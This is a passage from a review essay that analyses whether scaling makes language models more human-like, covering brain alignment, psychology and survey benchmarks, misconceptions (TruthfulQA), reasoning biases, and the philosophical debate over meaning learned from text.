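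Hong, Shao and Feng suggest that emotional meaning depends on bodily and social experience that models trained on text lack. They may be right, but low overlap is ambiguous evidence. Low overlap means that a model's ratings help to predict listeners' brain activity in a way that people's ratings don't, so the model differs from the raters but not necessarily from the listeners.

### Creative thinking

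*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI data from 170 people who thought of unusual uses for objects such as a kite. It tested whether objects that produced similar brain activity also produced similar vectors in language models. This method doesn't fit a regression, so longer vectors can't improve the match by adding predictors.

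Among models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, larger ones more closely matched activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in creative thought. The correlation between model size and match was r = 0.55 for vectors computed at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. It was weaker for vectors averaged over all the prompt's tokens and for vectors from the answer. Within the Gemma 3 family, however, the correlation stayed positive even during the answer, so mixing families with different training may have hidden an effect of size.

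## Psychology experiments, moral choices and surveys

Psychologists and pollsters ask people questions such as how much someone is to blame, whom a car should spare in a crash, or whether the economy is fair. Larger models usually give answers closer to people's average answers. Whether a model also reproduces the range of people's answers depends more on its later training and on how researchers ask the question than on its size. Most of these studies compare models only with people, so they can show whether models become more human-like, but not whether they also move away from the statistics of their training text.

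### Average judgments in 258 experiments

In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. The experiments test everyday reasoning, such as working out what someone wants or what caused an accident, and some use images or videos. Each model answered every question ten times, with instructions and answer options closely matched to those the human participants saw.

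The researchers measured fit with R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. Each question answered on a rating scale gives one pair of averages. In multiple-choice questions, each option gives a pair, the share of people who chose it and the share of the model's ten answers that were that option. They calculated R² for each experiment and then averaged the results.

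R² measures the pattern of answers but not their level. If people rate the blame in three stories at 20, 50 and 80 and a model rates it at 10, 25 and 40, R² is 1. Squaring also removes the sign of a correlation, so a model with exactly the opposite pattern would score 1 too. For the same reason, random answers to the text experiments scored 0.07 instead of zero.

Among models with published weights, fit (R²) rose with size, with a correlation of 0.81 for text and for video and about 0.75 for images. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, R² on text rose from 0.08 at 0.8 billion parameters, no better than random, to 0.12 at 2 billion, 0.30 at 4 billion, 0.35 at 9 billion and 0.49 at 35 billion. The benefit may fade beyond that, since Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.48.

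Newer models tend to be larger, so Wu and colleagues fitted a regression with both size and release date. Larger size still predicted a better fit for text, images and video. With size accounted for, release date significantly predicted fit only for video.

The best fit on text was 0.59, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. The comparable figure for people was 0.93. To get it, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves and correlated the halves' average answers. Half a sample gives noisier averages than a full one, so they adjusted the correlation upwards before squaring it:

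```
r(full sample)  =  2r / (1 + r)
```

For example, a correlation of 0.93 between halves becomes 1.86/1.93, or 0.964, and its square is 0.93. Only 80 of the text experiments had enough individual answers for this calculation. The best model scored 0.60 on those 80, so the gap remains when both figures come from the same experiments.

Noise in the human data explains little of the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. In three of the 15, however, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did.

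### Are the models too good to be human-like?

A model could also differ from people because it reasons better than they do. Wu and colleagues tested this on the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, not a significant difference. Gemini matched people's answers better in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (r = 0.72). The researchers found no evidence that superhuman models become less human-like.

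This test is weak. It covers only 11 experiments, so the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.19 to 0.93. The researchers also deliberately chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, which leaves little room for a model to do better. Gemini was, if anything, the less accurate of the two. Problems on which most people make an intuitive error would be a much better test.

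A stronger argument is that many of the other experiments have no right answer, so better reasoning can't explain why a model assigns blame differently from most people.

In one of the worst mismatches between people and models, a hidden program has produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether it is likely to produce 41. Only 2 of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, because all the numbers are odd. In another, Fred says his new laptop cost $51. People gave that exact price a probability of only about 19% and spread the rest over other prices, including $500 and $1,000. Gemini gave it 100%. The researchers picked these two cases because the disagreement was extreme, so they aren't typical.

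### Whom should the car spare?

The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about which characters a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 270 million to 1 trillion parameters. (A model counts twice if it ran both with and without extended reasoning.)

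The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the characters' age, their number and whether they are crossing legally. The effect of a factor is the average change in the probability of being spared when only that factor changes. If people spared a group 70% of the time when its members were young and 40% when they were elderly, the effect of age would be 0.30. Each model therefore has nine effects, as do people as a whole, and the distance between them is

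```
D  =  √[ Σ (model's effect − people's effect)² ]
```

This distance fell as models grew, roughly following a power law, where S is the number of parameters:

```
D  ∝  S^(−0.10)
```

Making a model ten times as large reduces the distance by about 21%, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance requires a model about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as large. The largest model in the study had about 3,700 times as many parameters as the smallest, so by this formula its distance should be 56% lower.

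The formula explains half the variation in distance across models. A different curve, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by a fixed amount, explains 47%, so the data don't clearly favour a power law. The sizes of the closed models, such as GPT and Claude, are outside estimates, so their place on the curve is uncertain. Release date made no difference once size was accounted for, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to reveal slow changes.

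Extended reasoning brought models, mainly small ones, closer to people. Takemoto's fullest regression implies that the distance from people is about 30% lower with extended reasoning at 1 billion parameters, but only 9% lower at 100 billion. It also implies that a tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 24% in ordinary models and 14% in reasoning models.

Part of the trend may reflect how well models understand the dilemmas more than their moral preferences. If a model answered at random, no factor would affect its choices, so its distance from human preferences would equal the overall strength of those preferences. A small model that can't follow the dilemmas would be at a similar distance. A model can also differ from people on this measure because it holds the same preference more strongly, for example if it always spares the larger group and people only usually do.

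The effects measured in people are averages too, mostly from participants in Western countries. A model could match them exactly without reflecting how countries or individuals disagree.

### Predicting how a group divides

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how a group's answers divide among the options. It combined 20 datasets, including opinion polls, gambles, personality tests and moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

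Their score uses the total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one set of percentages into the other. It compares a model's prediction with a guess that every option is equally popular:

```
score  =  100 × [ 1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split) ]
```

Suppose 80% of people would flip a switch to save more lives and 20% would not. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has a TVD of 0.10, while an even split has a TVD of 0.30, so the model scores 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split scores 0 and anything worse scores below 0. If people divide evenly, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers replaced the denominator with its average over all the questions in a dataset.

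The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Each doubling of model size added roughly the same number of points. The leading models did best on opinion polls and personality questions and worse on gambles and Moral Machine dilemmas. Extra reasoning made little difference, unlike in Takemoto's study, and lowered Claude's score slightly to 39.46.

### The average and the spread

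A model can match a group's average answer without matching the individual answers. If half of a group rates someone's blame at 0 and the other half at 100, a model that always answers 50 matches the average with an answer that nobody in the group gave.

Current models' answers vary less than people's. When Wu and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. This low variation also reduces R² on multiple-choice questions, because a model that always picks people's most common answer gives that option a share of 1 and the others 0, while people's shares lie in between.

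The models estimate the variation in people's answers more accurately than they reproduce it when asked the same question repeatedly. When the researchers asked Gemini to estimate how a group of people would answer, its typical divergence from the human distribution on text experiments was 0.11, compared with 0.29 for its repeated answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Among open models, larger ones also tended to give better estimates, with a correlation of −0.83 between size and divergence on text experiments.

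Instruction tuning seems to be one reason for the narrow range of answers. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people divide evenly among the options. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76% to 24% on a question with two options.

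They explain this by what each kind of training rewards. A base model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to something writers do say, so it learns to cover the whole range. Later training rewards answers people prefer, and a model can do well by concentrating on one of them. In a statistical breakdown, tuning lost the models 1.74 points by narrowing their predictions but gained them 6.46 in other ways, probably including better understanding of instructions, for a net gain of 4.72.

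However, the scoring could produce much of this pattern even if neither model knew which questions divide people. Take a dataset of two questions, one on which people split 90/10 and one on which they split 50/50. One model always predicts 50/50, and another always gives the first option 70% and the second 30%:

| Question | Score of the 50/50 model | Score of the 70/30 model |
|---|---|---|
| People split 90/10 | −100 | 0 |
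| People split 50/50 | 100 | 0 |

Replacing the 50/50 model with the 70/30 one gains 100 points where people agree and loses 100 where they differ. The result for real models is good evidence that tuning makes predictions less even, but weaker evidence that base models have learned how opinions divide. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) cites an earlier test that raises a similar worry. The 43 models tested answered a US census survey almost at random, so a good match with people could simply mean that people's answers were almost evenly split.

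### Size or later training?

Neither CogGym nor the Moral Machine study can separate the effect of size from the effect of instruction tuning. Every model in CogGym was instruction-tuned except Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. In the Moral Machine study, Takemoto preferred tuned models because base models often gave unusable replies. A trend among tuned models could arise because larger models learn more about people from text, because they benefit more from tuning, or for both reasons.

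SimBench includes base models, and their scores rise much less steeply. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −3.0 | not tested |
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 | not tested |
| 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the base models gained less than 5 points and the tuned models gained about 40. The other families were less regular. OLMo 2 base models rose from 2.6 at 7 billion parameters to 15.9 at 32 billion. But Gemma 3 base models dropped from 7.7 at 12 billion to 5.5 at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 dropped from 4.1 at 8 billion to 1.2 at 70 billion.

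The Llama result may come from how the researchers ran the models. To save memory, they stored the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter base models in 4 bits each and those of the smaller ones in 8. In a check on a small tuned Llama model, 4-bit storage raised the TVD by 0.01 compared with full precision. That increase lowers the SimBench score by about 3 points, as much as the whole drop.

The steep rise in the tuned column may also partly reflect how the researchers questioned the models. They read off the probability of each answer option for base models, but asked tuned models to write a list of percentages, which gave much better scores than the probabilities did. Small tuned models may do badly partly because they are poor at writing such estimates. The table therefore does not separate the effects of tuning from those of the method.

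Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, isolated the effect of scale better by testing 85 base models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters that shared a design and a source of training text. Models with more training computation, which depends on both model size and the amount of text, gave more accurate probabilities for people's answers to the World Values Survey, their choices in psychology experiments and their later answers in a long-running American study. Computation explained 85% to 97% of the variation in prediction error (loss). Models can therefore learn to predict people better from text alone, without instruction tuning.

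The improvement was uneven. Using results from 35 other base models, the researchers concluded that scale alone would probably not improve predictions in at least a third of the psychology experiments. The weak cases include studies of risk aversion and a game in which people can use the rewards of some options to guess those of others. When the researchers trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on the experiments, the larger models did not predict significantly better in four of the five weakest cases.

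The survey results also provide a rare link to the training text. Models with better general abilities matched Canadians' opinions much better, but general ability explained only 6% of the variation in how well models matched Pakistanis' opinions. The relationship between general ability and matching local opinion was generally stronger for places whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text. Greater scale seems to help most with people about whom the training text contains a lot.

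Some of the study's forecasts are too optimistic. For Myanmar, the best model's divergence from the survey was 0.48, and divergence tended to fall by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in computation. Ziems and colleagues estimate that it would approach zero with 83 times as much computation. But this estimate assumes a straight-line trend, and a divergence cannot fall below zero, so progress must slow down at some point.

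### Giving an answer or estimating everyone's

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reached an apparently different conclusion from Hu and colleagues about later training. They collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the models' average surprisal on those responses. Base models of all sizes nearly always predicted the responses better than the same models after later training. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning.

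The narrower range of answers was not the whole cause. Narrowing alone would not have made the most probable response less accurate, but the tuned models' most probable response was right less often than the base models'.

The two studies asked models to do different things. In SimBench, a tuned model estimates how a whole group would answer, while Binz and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to one person's next response. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tried both approaches on the same models, with 59 questions about the economy from a US survey. In one test, a model played a survey participant many times, and another model sorted its free-text replies into the survey's answer categories. In the other, it estimated the percentages directly. These are the average distances from people's answers (TVD, so lower is better):

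| Model | Playing participants: base | Playing participants: tuned | Estimating: base | Estimating: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |

Base models were better at playing participants, and tuned models were usually better at estimating. This explains how both earlier studies could be right.

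The two OLMo sizes also suggest that the effect of scale depends on the task. The larger models gave better estimates, whether tuned or not, but were slightly worse at playing participants. Two sizes from one family can't establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to treat a rising SimBench score as evidence that larger models behave more like a population.

Even the base models weren't very good at playing participants. They scored about the same as an even split would have (0.271). They had a clearer advantage on a measure that treats a neighbouring answer as a smaller mistake than a distant one. They also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them.

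Matching a population is also easier than matching the individuals in it. Binz and colleagues found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved its predictions of that person's responses. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models can reproduce a survey's overall results reasonably well while failing to match individuals and distorting subgroups.

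### Newer models

The newest models in SimBench date from April 2025. Later models are better at estimating opinion, but there is still a difference between estimating answers and giving them. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made the best estimates, with a distance of 0.142. Its developer hasn't released a base version, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the training after the base stage contributed. CogGym covers models released up to April 2026, and even the best of them remained far from the human figure. Over the same two years, models improved much faster on standard tests of mathematics, science and coding.

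Binz and colleagues found that base models predicted people's responses better with each recent generation of Qwen, but that the disadvantage of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Later training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Centaur started as a base model with 70 billion parameters, and training it on human responses also improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations in experiments outside its training data. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a similar approach that trains base models on a broad collection of human behaviour, and reports that larger versions did better.

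But size may matter little once a model has learned from enough human judgments. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained three models with about 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. All three predicted between 56.2% and 57.0% of people's choices in new cases.

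## Human misconceptions and reasoning errors

Mistakes that many people make also appear in what they write, so when a model repeats one, it is hard to tell whether it has become more like people or more like its training text. In older models, some common human errors became more frequent with size. Newer models make many of these errors less often, and changes in training explain this better than size does.

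### Questions about popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The paper distinguishes two reasons for a model's wrong answer. The first is that the model has not learned well enough from its training text, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1,241 × 123 (the answer is 152,643). A better model of the text should make fewer errors like this. The second is that the false answer is likely in the text itself, in which case a better model should give it more often. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods.

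TruthfulQA includes 437 questions left from a larger set after those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right were discarded. Another 380 were written using the experience gained from this filtering, but were not tested on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror," while the 175-billion-parameter model predicted seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

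Some of the small models' advantage came from giving less informative answers than larger models. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between true and false answers and couldn't give an uninformative one. None of the models did significantly better than guessing on this version of the test.

Discarding questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right also made the test harder for that model in particular. This can't explain the decline in GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used to choose the questions. The form of the questions doesn't seem to be the cause either, because larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia.

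Although the test is about human misconceptions, it gives limited evidence of how closely models resemble people. Its human score of 94% comes from one person who answered 250 questions and could use the internet. The researchers did not measure how many people hold each misconception or how often the training text states it. Some of the false answers probably resemble the text more than what people believe. For example, GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

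Newer models do better, even small ones. GPT-3's best result was 58% truthful answers, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 100 of the questions, and reports that 66% of its answers were truthful and 59% were both truthful and informative. That model has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, so size can't explain the improvement. Better training could, but the questions have been public since 2021 and may have been in the model's training data.

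### Does the trend reverse?

Amin (2026) argues in *Lying Is Just a Phase* that truthfulness falls with scale up to a certain size and then rises. The study compares the scores of 63 base models from 16 families on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.989, so truthfulness scores fell almost linearly as commonsense scores rose. Among Llama, Falcon and OPT models with more than 7 billion parameters, the correlation was above +0.78.

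The evidence for the fall is good because the Pythia models share their training text, and the correlation was also about −0.98 within each of three other families (BLOOM, Cerebras and GPT-Neo).

The evidence for the later rise is much weaker. Amin puts Pythia's turning point at about 3.5 billion parameters, but the correlation of −0.989 includes the two Pythia models above that size and leaves little room for a rise between them. The uncertainty range for the turning point, 2.9 to 13.4 billion, extends beyond the size of the largest Pythia model. OPT supposedly turns at 0.12 billion parameters, roughly the size of its smallest model, yet its two scores have a negative correlation overall (−0.43).

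The positive correlation also combines data from families with different training. If one developer used better text than another, its models might score higher on both tests, which would produce a positive correlation even if truthfulness fell with size in every family. To check for this, Amin took 27 models from 14 families and subtracted each family's average scores. The correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.82. But the study had grouped these models together because their two scores rose together from one size to the next, so the positive correlation within families partly reflects how the models were grouped.

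Training clearly matters, since Amin found no fall at any size in Phi or Qwen3, whose developers selected their training data more carefully. The study also reports a correlation of +0.72 across 34 recent frontier models, but this is between a coding test and a science test, neither of which measures misconceptions. In several older families, larger models repeat more misconceptions, but these results don't establish a size at which the trend reverses.

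### Trick problems

Reasoning errors rise and fall more clearly. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models 150 problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. They also tested 455 people. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half the cave? The tempting answer is 30 days, half of 60. But the colony doubles on the last day, so it must fill half the cave on day 59:

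```
share of the cave filled on day t  =  2^(t − 60)

day 59:   2^(−1)    =  1/2
day 30:   2^(−30)   ≈  one billionth
```

These are the results for all 150 problems, with the GPT-3 models in order of size:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
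| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Tempting answers mostly replaced nonsense, such as babbage's estimate of about 10 days for the bats, so the rise does not mean that reasoning got worse with size. The 15% of correct answers from the two smaller models were mostly accidental, because these models tended to repeat a number from the question, which happens to solve one type of problem. Apart from these accidental successes, GPT-3 models of every size nearly always gave the tempting answer when they made sense of a problem, and larger models made sense of more problems.

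Size is also an unlikely cause of the fall. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for chat, so the two are probably about the same size. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, which helps, but ChatGPT-4 still answered 88% correctly when told to give only the shortest possible answer. ChatGPT-4's training data may have included many similar problems. Davinci-003's accuracy on problems like the one about bats rose from 12% to 92% after seven solved examples.

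Practice on similar problems is less likely to explain the results of a second test, which used 50 varied questions with a false assumption. One example, from an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), is "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" In the published version, davinci-003 accepted the false assumption 72% of the time and people 64% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 noticed the problem in 88% of the questions.

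A rise followed by a fall can therefore have more than one cause. Here, the models first became able to understand the problems and later to avoid the traps, which resembles the explanation for the U-shaped trends on tasks like Memo Trap. Davinci-003 gave the tempting answer more often than people do, and ChatGPT-4 almost never gave it, so the models did not simply approach human behaviour. On problems that most people get wrong, which CogGym largely lacked, ChatGPT-4 had clearly become less human-like.

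### Believable conclusions and bad logic

People often accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, illustrate this with two arguments:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

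People are much more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. All the models tested, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of PaLM 2, also judged arguments more accurately when the logical answer was the believable one. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they did not necessarily depend less on believability. Instruction tuning made no consistent difference.

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2, all base models, with 139 people on 64 kinds of syllogism, which are arguments with two premises. The syllogisms were about unrelated groups, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, which removed the influence of prior beliefs. Accuracy mostly rose with model size, though the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest. The best model reached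 about 75%, compared with about 50% for people.

These accuracies cover only the 27 kinds of syllogism that have a valid conclusion. For the other 37, the right answer is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave. People were also reluctant to give this answer, but much less so. Including these 37 kinds would lower the best model's accuracy to about 32%.

Some syllogisms lead most people to the same wrong conclusion. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The premises do imply that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, but people gave that answer only 3% of the time. Larger PaLM 2 models were somewhat more prone to confident errors of this kind, even though they made fewer errors overall.

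### Fewer errors, but more human ones

A model's errors can become more human-like while it makes fewer of them. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave Qwen2.5 models 3,202 multiple-choice questions for which they had real students' answers. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that picked among them at random would choose the students' most common mistake a third of the time. The last column multiplies the two before it:

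| Parameters | Wrong answers | Share matching students' most common mistake | Number matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1,781 | 51.6% | 919 |
| 3 billion | 1,078 | 55.9% | 603 |
| 14 billion | 561 | 58.6% | 329 |
| 72 billion | 435 | 59.3% | 258 |

The share rises while the number falls by more than two-thirds. The rise in the share may not mean that larger models think more like students, because the questions that the largest model still gets wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong option, which would raise the share for any model. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them got wrong would test this.

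*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 38 models. The study used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 new logic problems on which it predicts people will make a particular mistake. According to the theory, people keep several possibilities in mind and drop some too early. For example, people told that a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and then that she is quiet, tend to conclude that she is clever. But she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever.

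In models that users rated more highly, a larger share of the errors were the predicted ones (a rank correlation of 0.36). The share also rose with training computation in the 19 models with an available estimate. Neither accuracy nor the overall rate of predicted errors changed significantly with users' ratings. The models came from many developers, so differences in training may explain part of the trend.

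Human-like errors are not always the most common kind. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most wrong answers did not come from the biases that mislead people. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its responses.

### Recent tests of other biases

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases known from psychology, using more than 2.8 million responses. Having more than 32 billion parameters reduced bias in 39.5% of cases, so larger models were not reliably less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but made one worse.

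How well current chatbots do also depends on the bias being tested. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The chatbots did better than people on a logic task that tests for confirmation bias, except for ChatGPT in Russian. But they still made errors on questions about word frequency, where people tend to overestimate how common a word is if it comes to mind easily.

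Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models amplify human bias and that this gets worse with each generation. They focus mainly on social biases, which may not follow the same trend as errors on logic problems. Generations also differ in training as well as size, so even a steady increase in bias would not show that scale caused it. And if a model is more biased than people are, the excess bias makes it less like them.

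### Copying an error or sharing its cause

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways in which a model could acquire a human reasoning error. It could copy bad arguments that people have written, or it could learn from mostly sensible text to expect believable statements. In the second case, the model could make the error without ever having read an example of it. People may likewise rely on believability because it usually leads them to the right answer in familiar situations.

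Copying from training text is by far the more likely explanation for misconceptions such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Nothing about broken glass suggests this, and people who believe it also learned it from others.

Reasoning errors are harder to trace. In another of the trick problems, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. Davinci-003 subtracted 40 from 200 and gave $160 as the price of the rice cooker, which costs $80. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from such problems, which made simple subtraction correct, the model got all of them right. It seems to have solved the easier problem in both versions, and people's mistake is often explained the same way. It could have learned the faulty method from discussions of the famous original problem, about a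 bat and a ball, even though its answer was not a memorised number.

Another approach is to change something that affects people's errors and check whether it affects the model's in the same way. People's conclusions depend on the order of the premises, even though the order is logically irrelevant. Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises and found that most of the models made significantly fewer of the predicted errors. This is some evidence of a shared cause. But a language model also processes text in order, so its sensitivity to order could have a different cause.

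Models and people can also differ in the errors they make. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over D and 7, but people often choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. Lampinen and colleagues found that models made this mistake less often than people, but more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. This difference counts against the idea that models simply copy human errors, and against the idea that the errors have an identical cause in models and people, although the models' errors depended somewhat on the scoring method.

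*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models' cognitive biases come mainly from their initial training on text rather than from later instruction tuning. That doesn't settle whether models are copying bad arguments, because the initial text also contains ordinary believable statements. The most direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but remove the bad arguments and discussions of trick problems for one of them. If that model still preferred believable conclusions, copying could not be the whole explanation.

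A simpler test would work for misconceptions. Researchers could ask a representative sample of people to answer the TruthfulQA questions without internet access, and count how often each false answer appears in an open training corpus. They could then take the questions on which people's answers differ from the corpus, such as the one about the laws of robotics, and put them to models of several sizes trained on that corpus. The results would show whether the models' mistakes move towards what people believe or towards what they write as the models get larger.

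## What the trends say about what large models learn

Views differ on how much a program can learn from text alone. One view is that text lacks the connection between words and things, so more text can't supply it. Another is that text reflects how people's concepts fit together, so a better model of text recovers more of what people know. A third is that predicting people is a different skill from being a person, so an excellent predictor may be unlike the people it predicts. Many results fit more than one of these views, because a larger model that gives more right answers could be recovering people's knowledge or just predicting well. Cases where people are wrong or don't know the answer are more informative.

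### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) treat meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to something a speaker wants to communicate, usually about something outside language. They argue that a program can't learn these pairs from a corpus because a corpus contains only the expressions.

In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict one person's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

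The octopus handles small talk well. When the other person describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same request, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

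The amount of text makes no difference to this argument, since the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. People also keep saying new things, so no stock of memorised replies can cover them all. A larger model should therefore do better in familiar exchanges but still fail when a good reply depends on knowing what the words refer to.

Liu and colleagues expected Bender and Koller's octopus to exaggerate the gaps in what people write, and they presented their colour test as a test of the octopus. The largest models' good results count against that prediction. But Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on models getting colours wrong. The octopus could learn that "yellow" follows "most bananas are" and still be unable to pick out a banana. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, which could include an accurate list of colours.

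Current chatbots are not a clean test of the argument either, because their training often includes images and people's ratings of answers. Even a text corpus may contain more than Bender and Koller assume in their argument. They acknowledge that public code includes unit tests, which pair a program's input with its expected output. A model that could recognise these pairs might learn some of what the code means.

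### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" although they can't point to it, and "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such thing. A postage stamp made of glass, or one too small to see, would still be a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery. A model that has learned those relations has learned part of the concept. Another part is knowing what a stamp looks like, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks because it learns language only from intercepted messages.

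They think text can reveal these relations because people's concepts shaped it, much as the moon's movements can reveal gravity. They also draw on a mathematical result: a record of one changing quantity can sometimes be enough to reconstruct a system with several. A child's swing is a simple example. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, but suppose we record only the position, x. One reading doesn't tell us which way the swing is moving, but two readings a short time d apart do:

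```
velocity  ≈  [ x(t) − x(t − d) ] / d
```

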